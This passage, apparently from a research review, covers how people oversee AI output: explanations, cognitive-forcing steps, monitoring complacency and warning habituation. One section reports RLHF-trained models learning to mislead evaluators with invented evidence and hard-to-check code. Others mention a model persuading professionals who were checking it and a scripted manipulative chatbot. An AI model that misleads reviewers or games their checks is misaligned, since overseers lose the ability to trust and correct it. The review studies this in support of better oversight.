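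Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. In the Brazil example, the answer was yes, but the explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. This comparison rests on only three questions, and Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions. It is also discouraging that participants still accepted most of the wrong answers that the explanation contradicted. Kim and colleagues recommend highlighting contradictions, which would spare readers from having to find them.

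In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations that gave plain reasons raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, went further to get people to read. Their 320 participants predicted people's incomes or whether students would pass a course, with help from GPT-4o. The explanation appeared word by word, and the answer buttons appeared only once it was complete. After every answer, participants learned whether they had been right. Explanations still made no detectable difference to accuracy, whether they were neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. People followed the AI more when it gave explanations, both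 when it was right and when it was wrong.

Unread text is only part of the problem. Making people wait for a paragraph doesn't give them a way to test it, and a story about why a student will probably fail can sound sensible even if the student passes. Exploratory analyses by Marusich and colleagues suggest that the more persuasive explanations may even have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

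### Showing less

If reasons mostly persuade, designers could show fewer of them. A selective explanation includes only what bears on the decision, or accompanies only some outputs. For example, a coding agent might list the files in a folder without explanation but explain every deletion, mentioning only the files that have no other copy.

The experiments so far support this idea indirectly. Spillner and colleagues found that people spend more time when the AI disagrees with them, so an explanation is most likely to be read then. They propose letting users choose whether to see an explanation and which facts it should cover. The maze path that stopped at the wall was also selective in effect, since it left out everything after the mistake. But selection gives more power to whoever chooses what to explain. If the AI decides which of its own actions need explaining, the reviewer will see no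 explanation for a harmful command that the AI mistook for a harmless one. It would be safer to have ordinary software make that decision using fixed rules.

Another option is to withhold the reasons entirely. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, September 2026) reports that recommendations improved people's decisions when given without reasons, but not when given with them. The news report covers a field experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, in which participants screened real applications to MIT Solve, a platform that funds projects with a social purpose.

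The 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, made 3,002 decisions on whether to advance 48 health equity proposals to the next round. They worked without AI, with only GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, or with that recommendation and a written rationale. An independent panel of experts provided the standard for a good decision.

Screeners followed recommendations more when these came with a rationale, but the rationale did not improve their decisions. According to Wright, it made them particularly likely to follow advice to reject, including when the panel thought the proposal should have advanced. She quotes the latest version of the paper, which attributes this to "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

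An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), traces the extra compliance to subjective criteria, on which screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which a screener can look up in the application. This fits the argument that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer, since a screener has nothing to check a subjective judgement against. Screeners who clicked around more before deciding were more likely to override the AI's objective reasons for rejection, especially when they had the rationale, so some people did use it as a starting point for checking.

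The findings changed between versions, so they warrant caution. In the 2025 conference abstract, screeners with either kind of AI help outperformed those without any, and the rationale added no further benefit. In the version that Wright quotes, only the recommendation without a rationale improved decisions. In both versions, the rationale raised compliance without a matching gain in quality. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) concludes that the cleanest choice in screening is to withhold rationales, but calls for research on explanations that keep screeners critical.

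That advice suits screening better than approving an agent's actions. In screening, rejecting a good proposal is a loss, but the AI's recommendations were good enough on average that following them helped. A programmer approving commands from an agent that is nearly always right already follows it nearly always. Removing the description of a command would take away some misleading reassurance, but would also leave him with less information for spotting a rare error. For him it makes more sense to replace the agent's reasons with facts he can check.

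### When training rewards being convincing

The misleading explanations in these experiments were mostly accidental. Training can also push a model towards them, because a model trained on human approval can earn it by being right or by seeming right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training of this kind, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), teaches models to seem right.

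The experiment had two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could write and run tests. The evaluators judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

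During training, Wen and colleagues used an automatic stand-in for human approval. For the passages, they tried one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming tasks, the stand-in approved any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

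After training, the evaluators approved more answers, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more often correct. Overreliance rose sharply.

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

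Laziness does not explain this. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements ($3 instead of $1.50 on the passages), and used the full three minutes both before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests. Hasty raters were also not the only source of the problem, because the people whose judgements of arguments were used as a training signal had no time limit.

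After training, the models were better at getting past the checks that people use. Before training, a model might argue for one option and end up defending the other, which evaluators noticed. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. Some reviewers spotted contradictions with Theta, but that is less likely to work after training on approval, which removes contradictions from wrong answers as well as right ones.

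When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether the answers were correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. So the problem seems to be what the training rewarded. This is encouraging for tasks where software can determine the right answer, but reviewers matter most for tasks where it can't.

The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the test-based signal for programs was deliberately crude, so the size of the effect may differ in today's systems. Later experiments address parts of the finding but don't repeat the training. Marusich and colleagues instructed a model to write persuasive explanations instead of training it to, and those explanations made people follow wrong predictions more without improving their accuracy. The D^3 Institute at Harvard describes a study called *Persuasion Bombing*, in which professionals tried to validate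 a model's outputs and the model sometimes pushed back and tried to persuade them. If this is common, asking the AI for another explanation is a poor way to check the first one.

### The formats side by side

The table below lists what each format requires and how it affected acceptance of wrong outputs. Times from Spillner and colleagues are model estimates for the final choice alone, when the AI disagreed. Times from Kim and colleagues cover the whole question, when Theta was wrong, so times can be compared within each experiment but not between the two. A dash means there is no comparable timing.

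| Format | What the reader must do | Seconds | Effect on wrong outputs accepted | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential facts highlighted in the data | Glance at the colours | about 8, against 4 with no explanation | No clear change in switching to the AI's answer | Spillner and colleagues |
| Bar chart of influential facts | Find the relevant bars | about 13 | More switching to the AI's answer; little help in telling right from wrong | Spillner and colleagues |
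| Long text on influential facts | Read over 250 words | about 16, too few to read it all | More switching; misled 73% of people new to AI | Spillner and colleagues |
| Written path through a maze | Trace every step | – | Same as no explanation | Vasconcelos and colleagues |
| Highlighted path | Look for a crossed wall | – | Lower in hard mazes, no clear change in easy or medium ones | Vasconcelos and colleagues |
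| Path with the mistake in blue | Notice the colour | – | None accepted, among 15 people | Vasconcelos and colleagues |
| Paragraph of reasons | Read it and judge whether it is true | 63, against 53 with no explanation | Up from 78% to 83% | Kim and colleagues |
| Links to sources | Open them and compare | 83 | Down from 78% to 68% | Kim and colleagues |
| Reasons and links | Read, open and compare | 86 | Almost unchanged, 78% to 77% | Kim and colleagues |
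| Reasons that contradict themselves | Notice the conflict | – | 70%, against 83% when the reasons were consistent | Kim and colleagues |
| Rationale for passing or failing a proposal | Compare it with the application | – | More wrong advice to reject accepted than with a bare recommendation | Lane and colleagues |
| Argument from a model trained on approval | Check it against a long passage | 180, the full time allowed | Up from 41% to 65%, or from 47% to 70% | Wen and colleagues |

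## Experiments that make the reviewer think before accepting

Even the formats that exposed errors best, such as a highlighted path that ran through a wall, worked only if people looked at them. Cognitive forcing instead adds a step that reviewers must complete before accepting, in the hope that it will make them think.

The idea comes from medicine, where doctors work through checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or rule out an alternative. Studies there, which predate AI advice, had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that a checklist improved medical students' decisions in case scenarios, and that mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases after training in common biases. But in another experiment, training medical students in forcing strategies like these did not reduce their errors. Buçinca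 and colleagues distinguish such training, which people must remember to use, from steps that interrupt people as they decide, and they read the medical evidence as favouring the interruptions.

### Four kinds of step

The most familiar method is to have the reviewer give his own answer before he sees the AI's answer and explanation, then let him change it. If the AI disagrees, he may be curious why, and he has his own answer to compare its reasons with. This suits diagnosis better than approving an agent's commands, because a programmer reviewing a command hasn't written one of his own to compare it with. The nearest equivalent is to show him only the command and ask what it will change before he sees the agent's description.

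A forced wait delays the AI's suggestion by a fixed time. The person may form a guess while waiting and then check whether the explanation supports it.

An interface can also hide the suggestion until the person clicks for it. Someone who has asked for an explanation is more likely to read it, and unrequested advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts a person's first idea. But people may never ask. Most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source link.

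A partial explanation leaves some of the work to the reader. In a maze, the AI could highlight the first half of its path and let the person trace the rest. A coding agent could list the folders that a command would delete and let the programmer figure out whether he needs anything in them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret all such steps as changes in the time and effort that reading or accepting takes. A wait, for example, reduces the extra time needed for reading, because the reviewer has to wait whether he reads or not. This works only if the screen shows something useful during the wait and he can't spend the time on something else. Deciding first makes accepting take more effort, since he has to do much of the task before he can accept anything. But that holds only if he takes the first answer seriously, because a careless one takes almost no effort.

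### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these steps in 2021 with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from another list of ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. It was wrong on a quarter of the questions, always because it failed to recognise the most important ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates. Participants could notice this mistake by looking at the photograph.

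Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once, sometimes with a note when the AI was unsure. Before seeing the suggestion, others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds while the AI was supposedly processing the image, or click a button. Another group worked without AI. Each person used two of the designs.

When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time with plain explanations and 27% of the time with forcing. People without AI found it in 49% of the same cases, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Overreliance, measured on the same choice, fell from 64% with plain explanations to 48% with forcing. The three forcing steps did not differ reliably from each other, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people wait over having them decide first. The note about the AI's uncertainty made no reliable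 difference either.

Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. They did much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The published averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, but they are too imprecise to establish a difference of that size. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that forcing reduced reliance on both correct and incorrect advice.

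Wrongful rejections matter more when errors are rare. Suppose the same rates held for a coding agent that is wrong in 20 of 1,000 requests. With forcing, reviewers would catch about 4 more errors but wrongly reject about 49 more of the 980 harmless requests. That could still be worthwhile, since deleting irreplaceable work is far worse than rejecting about a dozen harmless commands for each error caught. The added time is harder to justify, because a 30-second wait on each of 200 requests would take 100 minutes of the programmer's afternoon.

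Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest using the strongest steps only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. If software could pick out the riskiest tenth of requests, the waits would add up to 10 minutes. But it is hard to predict which cases those are. An AI that reports its uncertainty can help, except with errors it makes confidently.

People also tended to do better when the advice was wrong if they used designs they liked and trusted less, though the correlation was modest. On average, participants found the forcing designs more complex than plain explanations, but they did not reliably trust or like them less. A team that chose its review interface by user preference might still choose a less effective one.

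### Does forcing fail people who dislike thinking?

Summaries of the meal experiment often report that forcing helped some people more than others. Communications of the ACM reports that people already more inclined to reason gained the most, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites the experiment as evidence that people with a high need for cognition benefit more. If so, forcing would work best on reviewers who already tend to think explanations through, and they need it least.

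Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition with four questions and split participants at the median. The table gives their results for cases when the AI was wrong. "Reliable" means statistically significant.

| When the AI was wrong | Plain explanation | Forcing | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High need for cognition** | | | |
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | Yes |
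| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | Yes |
| Chose some other wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | No |
| Got the full decision right | 2% | 11% | Yes |
| **Low need for cognition** | | | |
| Found the right ingredient | 9% | 26% | Yes |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | 50% | 37% | No |
| Chose some other wrong ingredient | 38% | 39% | No |
| Got the full decision right | 3% | 6% | No |

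Only the high scorers gained reliably on the full decision, which required finding the right ingredient and choosing the best replacement. But the low scorers improved almost as much as the high scorers at finding the ingredient, from 9% to 26%. Finding the ingredient is closer to an overseer's job, because that was the choice the AI got wrong. Choosing the best replacement came afterwards and depended on judging flavours and carbohydrates. Among people who found the right ingredient with forcing, roughly four in ten high scorers also chose the best replacement, compared with about a quarter of the low scorers.

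The result for overreliance is also less clear than it looks. Overreliance fell by about a quarter in both groups, but the fall among low scorers could have been chance. Buçinca and colleagues tested each group separately, and finding a reliable effect in only one does not establish that the groups differ. The experiment supports the claim that forcing helped people who dislike effortful thinking notice the AI's mistake but did not reliably help them finish the task. It does not support the broader claim that forcing fails them.

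Only the high scorers trusted and liked the forcing designs reliably less than plain explanations. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people with less motivation to think might accept stricter steps and benefit more from them, but did not test this.

Need for cognition is a poor proxy for motivation at work, since someone who loves puzzles may still click through approvals without thinking. The experiment's low pay makes it more relevant to such a person. Forcing helped even though participants had very little money at stake in any one answer. They earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes, and only the best performer in each batch received a $3 bonus.

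These results leave out the most careless people. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited, because more than 55% of the time these people had chosen an ingredient that was not on the plate. That is a sensible way to clean data for most purposes, but the excluded people may resemble the worst reviewers, and the results don't show whether a forced step would have made them look.

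### Partial explanations and questions about a plan

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues studied partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) list partial explanations among the designs that have reduced overreliance, but *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites the same work for the finding that they reduce overreliance less than full ones. Both can be right if a partial explanation reduces overreliance more than no explanation but less than a full one. In that case, a designer who already has a full explanation that people can check would do worse by withholding part of it.

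Ghosh and colleagues studied something closer to a coding agent's work. Many AI tools now present a plan before or alongside their output, and users can approve the plan as carelessly as they approve anything else. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that a language model had written for five tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps.

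Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then only clicked "Proceed". Another had to choose a step of the plan and identify an assumption behind it, from a short list or in their own words. A third picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A fourth did both exercises. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which Ghosh and colleagues checked for mentions of the planted errors.

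People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who considered what might go wrong missed the most. The difference between these two groups was the only reliable one in overreliance. Neither exercise, nor the two together, did reliably better than the "Proceed" button. The paper's recommendation to ask about assumptions therefore rests mainly on a comparison with another forcing step, which might have been harmful, rather than with doing nothing.

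The recommendation looks even weaker in the paper's further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks and links looking for assumptions to *less* accurate feedback than clicking "Proceed". But in this analysis people also did better on the plans with errors, whereas in the raw results they did worse. The analysis may have scored accuracy backwards. Until someone resolves the conflict, the experiment is weak evidence for any of the exercises.

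Participants also rated the what-if exercise as more helpful, although those who did it missed the most errors. As in the meal experiment, participants' opinions of a step were a poor indicator of its effect.

Questions about a plan are also badly suited to revealing a step that the AI left out, because they direct attention to the steps it listed. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues more broadly that existing forcing designs still revolve around the machine's recommendation, because that is the only option they explain. They push people to think of alternatives but give them little help in doing so. A programmer who has carefully considered why the agent plans to delete a folder may still not ask whether anything needs deleting. The paper proposes support that starts from the hypotheses a person is considering.

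### Warnings with and without homework

*AI Watchdog* tested forcing in conversations with a chatbot. Its 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a language model that followed a script. At set points, the model used a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or favouring a brand, and participants then had to make a decision. A separate program monitored the conversation for these tactics.

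Without protection, participants went along with the model in 71.7% of decisions. Compliance fell to 53.7% when the monitoring program displayed a warning at the moment of manipulation. Another group saw the same warning but also had to write a reply before continuing. The researchers expected this group to do best, but its compliance did not differ detectably from that of people with no protection. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand also had no clear effect on their decisions, with or without a writing exercise.

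The researchers suggest that writing a reply may have used up attention that people needed to examine the message. They did not measure attention, so this is a guess. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. Participants also had little reason to resist the chatbot, because none of them had to stay in the hotel it persuaded them to choose.

The plain warning worked without making people more likely to report noticing manipulation. The theory behind forcing, that people make better decisions because they think harder, does not easily explain this. The result is encouraging for designers whose reviewers are unmotivated, because the warning helped without requiring effort from the reviewers. But a warning needs a program that can detect the problem. The program in this experiment agreed with the script about 80% of the time, and it was checking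 for tactics the researchers had chosen in advance.

*AI Watchdog* also cites a study by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which people made decisions about mental health emergencies with advice from a biased AI. Cognitive forcing did not reduce the effect of the bias. Thinking longer may not help much when a person has no independent way to tell that the advice is biased, or already shares the bias.

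### When deciding first doesn't help

The most serious challenge to deciding first comes from a randomised study of 48 physicians, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 and described in *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026). The physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. Over successive blocks, the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

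In one block the AI was wrong every time, but only six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that it had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said it had.

One group of physicians gave their own classification before seeing the AI's. This did not improve performance overall. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

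The gap in the final block may be partly due to chance, because the groups were small. The study also tested only one skill, more than a third of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so suddenly or completely. But the finding that deciding first brought no overall benefit is harder to dismiss, because the participants had relevant expertise and knew they were in an experiment.

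Other evidence supports having reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first. This shows that order affects deference, but deferring less helps only if the person's own answer is better than the AI's.

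The meal and heart-sound experiments may differ in how well participants could judge the answer themselves. Most people can recognise a plate of pasta, so a participant who looked at the photograph had a fair chance of noticing what the AI had missed. In the final block of the heart-sound study, the researchers mismatched what physicians heard with what they saw, so answering first may have done little to protect physicians from the AI's mistakes. If this is right, making programmers think before accepting a command can help those who could judge it but don't try, and does little for those who cannot judge it. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

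The order also affects the AI's answers. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, compared a language model that gave its opinion first with one that responded after the clinician. The model then synthesised the two opinions. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the model often repeated what the clinician had said, despite instructions to reason independently. When it went second, its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it went first. The sample was only 58 cases, but the gap is large.

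If the AI sees a clinician's decision before giving its own opinion, it may only echo the clinician's answer. The clinician may then reasonably feel more confident, and the echo can remove the disagreement that was supposed to make them think again. Software can avoid this by recording the AI's opinion before the AI sees the clinician's, and showing it after the clinician has decided.

### Complying without thinking

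Software can make reviewers wait, click or type, but they can easily do all of these without considering the answer.

| Step | What the software can enforce | How a reviewer can comply without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first | Some answer before the AI's appears | Guess, then switch to the AI's answer |
| Forced wait | A delay | Look at something else until it ends |
| Help on request | A click before the explanation opens | Accept without opening it, or open it and accept |
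| Partial explanation | A response to the missing part | Fill in whatever sounds plausible |
| Question about a plan | A choice or a sentence | Pick the first option every time |

In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, no answer to the questions counted as wrong, and participants could move on after examining one step of the plan. This keeps the exercise light, but a reviewer in a hurry could finish it without learning anything about the plan. An advantage of deciding first is that an organisation can check reviewers' first answers on cases where it knows the truth. If a reviewer's first answers are no better than chance, deciding first isn't working.

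Laboratory tasks can also force people to think in ways that real work doesn't. Buçinca and colleagues note that many experiments on explanations ask people to predict an AI's output instead of making a decision with its help. Participants have to study the explanation to make the prediction. This requirement is a strong form of forcing, so such experiments probably overstate how well people will use the same explanations on the job.

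Reviewers may also learn to get around a step only after meeting it many times. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and Ghosh and colleagues' sessions about an hour, so neither can show what happens after days or weeks. People stop noticing repeated security warnings. A question that makes a programmer stop and think at first could become one he clicks through by the end of the week, or it could get him into the habit of checking what a command deletes. To find out which, researchers would have to study the same people doing the same job for weeks, and measure whether they still catch errors as well as whether they still complete the step.

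## Studies of long monitoring and of differences between people

Most experiments on explanations are short and give people only one task, but a programmer may approve requests all afternoon while writing his own code. Research on how people monitor automated equipment comes closer to those conditions, although its participants watched instruments or searched pictures instead of reading explanations. Some of these studies also test whether certain people monitor better than others.

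### The flight-simulator experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants had to catch themselves. Its reliability stayed either low or high throughout for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

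After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so complacency does not seem to require an excellent system. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

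A programmer who approves requests between other jobs is likely to miss more than one who does nothing else for a while. Experiments in which people only read an explanation and make a decision probably overstate how closely they would read at work. If so, an organisation might gain more by setting aside ten undisturbed minutes for the riskiest requests than by rewriting the explanations. These periods may need to be short, because the sessions lasted no longer than half an hour, which Bainbridge gave as the limit for visual attention when little happens.

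*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that both novices and experts become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome this. It also reports that automation bias affects both individuals and teams, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, such as overlooking a problem because no warning appeared, and errors of commission, such as approving a deletion because the agent recommended it. A notice telling reviewers to read every explanation carefully is therefore unlikely to help much.

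Briefly giving people the automated task worked better. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) used a similar simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Everyone detected few automation failures during the first 40 minutes. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine-monitoring task for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took it over. A comparison group kept the automation throughout. After the automation resumed, the first two groups detected significantly more of its failures.

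For a programmer, the nearest equivalent might be to spend ten minutes working out what each command would do, with the agent's descriptions hidden. He would do this only occasionally, rather than deciding first on every request, and the benefit should carry over to later requests. That carry-over is a guess, because nobody in the simulator had explanations to read. Giving the exercise only to people who need it would require knowing who is missing errors, which is rarely clear from approval records.

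### Rare targets

Even people who are trying to find something miss it more often when it is rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports the results of 141 students who looked for a letter T among 24 similar shapes. The students found 58% of the Ts when half of the displays contained one, and 40% when a tenth did. They also gave up sooner when Ts were rare, deciding that a display had no T after 4.9 seconds rather than 6.5.

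Giving up sooner can be reasonable. If the students had searched 1,000 displays containing 100 Ts as thoroughly as they searched when Ts were common, they would have found about 18 more Ts, but also raised about 14 more false alarms and spent 25 minutes longer. Finding those extra Ts would easily justify the time and false alarms if each T were a tumour, but not if a miss did little harm.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, give a different explanation, based on a study of 60 people who searched for rare or common targets. The two accounts are compatible, since a person whose mind has wandered may also stop looking early, but they have different implications for design. A shorter AI explanation helps an overseer who stops reading early, but not one whose mind is wandering.

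Each kind of target also seems to have its own miss rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a programmer who often catches failing tests may still miss a command that sends a password to an outside server, because he has never seen one.

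The low-prevalence effect is hard to reduce. Peltier and Becker list remedies that Wolfe and others tried without success, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. The failure of forced slowing suggests that adding a forced wait to every approval may not help overseers either. Periods with many targets and feedback did raise detection, but they also raised false alarms. Extra reward for rare targets helps too, though *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rarity had more influence than reward when the two conflicted. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners also showed the effect.

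Reviewing a long set of code changes is much like these searches because the error could be anywhere. A programmer shown a dangerous one-line command does not have to search for it, but can still fail to consider what it does. Experiments with letters and luggage are less informative about that failure.

### Warnings that people stop looking at

People pay less attention to things they see repeatedly, including warnings. Psychologists call this habituation. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

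Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, used a brain scanner and an eye tracker to study 15 people over five days. Each day, participants saw 40 computer security warnings four times each, mixed with images of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings looked the same every time. The other half changed each time, by gaining a symbol or a red background, or by jiggling or growing as they appeared.

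The number of times people's eyes paused on a warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. They had three seconds for each warning, and the time they spent looking at it fell from 2.35 to 2.08 seconds. They still looked for most of the time they had, perhaps because they had to rate what they saw. Attention partly recovered overnight. It fell more slowly for the warnings that changed, but recovered no better overnight.

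Vance and colleagues then ran a three-week field experiment with people installing apps on their mobile devices. They saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average, but heeded them substantially less as the weeks went by. Adherence fell much more slowly among people whose warnings changed in appearance, and was still high after three weeks. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports a 20 percent benefit from varying the warnings' appearance.

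An earlier experiment suggests that people may habituate to approval prompts, which share a layout but contain a different command each time. Vance and colleagues report that Bravo-Lillo and others showed people a dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% of people noticed the change immediately. If programmers behave similarly, most would take request sixty-one for the same box as before, even with an explanation that the command deletes a folder.

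Changing the box's appearance may get a programmer to look at it, but the box still has to contain useful information. If the appearance changes at random, and harmless requests turn red as often as dangerous ones, he will learn that red doesn't signal danger. It would be better to change it only for kinds of commands that ordinary software can recognise as risky, and rarely enough that the change stays unusual. The field experiment does not test this, because its warnings changed only to look new.

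### Measuring personality

Rare targets and habituation affect nearly everyone, but perhaps not equally. Employers would like to know in advance who will keep checking, and three questionnaire measures are obvious candidates for predicting this.

To measure need for cognition, researchers have people rate how well statements describe them, such as "I prefer complex problems to simple ones." A common short version of the scale has six statements, each rated from 1 to 5. Splitting participants at the median, as in the meal experiment, makes results easy to present but can put people with nearly identical scores into opposite groups.

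Conscientiousness is one of the "Big Five" personality traits. Peltier and Becker used the Mini-IPIP, a questionnaire that covers all five traits with 20 statements. It is quick to complete but measures each trait coarsely, because it has only about four statements per trait, mostly on everyday matters such as tidiness and doing chores promptly.

Complacency potential is more specific to automation. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a rating scale for it in 1993, with questions about everyday automation such as cash machines and cruise control. In theory, people who readily trust and rely on such devices will monitor automated systems less. But the scale measures attitudes, and a programmer who trusts cash machines completely may still check every deletion.

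In Peltier and Becker's study of 141 people, conscientiousness had almost no correlation with finding rare targets (−0.04). The 95% interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.13, so the data are hard to reconcile with a strong benefit but compatible with a small one. There was reason to expect a benefit, because an analysis of 65 studies that they cite found that conscientiousness and neuroticism were the traits that best predicted motivation to perform.

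This is weak evidence about conscientiousness at work. The students took part for course credit, and the cognitive and personality tests took about an hour. A conscientious person's advantage may appear only after months of dull, unsupervised work. Peltier and Becker also excluded 14 of the 158 students they recruited for not completing every task, and those students may have been less conscientious than the rest. It is still plausible that conscientious overseers do better, as Sterz and colleagues expect, but the experiment does not support it.

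### Explanations and need for cognition

There is more research on need for cognition and AI advice. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided whether to approve loan applications. After eight practice cases with feedback, they judged eight more and earned 12 pence for each correct decision. Some worked without AI, while others saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy, either alone or with one of four kinds of explanation. The AI was right on five of the eight applications.

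Among the 192 people who saw explanations, high scorers on need for cognition were no more accurate than low scorers. The estimated difference was close to zero (0.03 in log-odds, *p* = .78). High scorers also did not find the task reliably easier. Both groups said that the applicant's details mattered most to them, then the explanation, then the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. Cau and Spano had expected low scorers to rely mainly on the AI's prediction and treat the explanation as a last resort. The self-reports may exaggerate how much people used the explanation.

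None of the explanations reliably improved accuracy by the study's strict standard. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an application would have to change to get the opposite decision, came closest. People found them harder to understand than explanations that showed how much each fact counted.

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, the same researchers (Cau and Spano, 2025) later reanalysed part of these data together with an experiment on screening job candidates. They compared two kinds of explanation across 242 people. A local explanation shows how much each fact about an applicant counted for or against the decision. A model-centric explanation gives a rule or a summary of how the AI generally decides.

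When the AI was right, local explanations helped people somewhat, raising the odds of a correct decision by about half. When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, the effect depended on need for cognition:

| Share who accepted the wrong advice | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition | 28% | 11% |
| High need for cognition | 17% | 24% |

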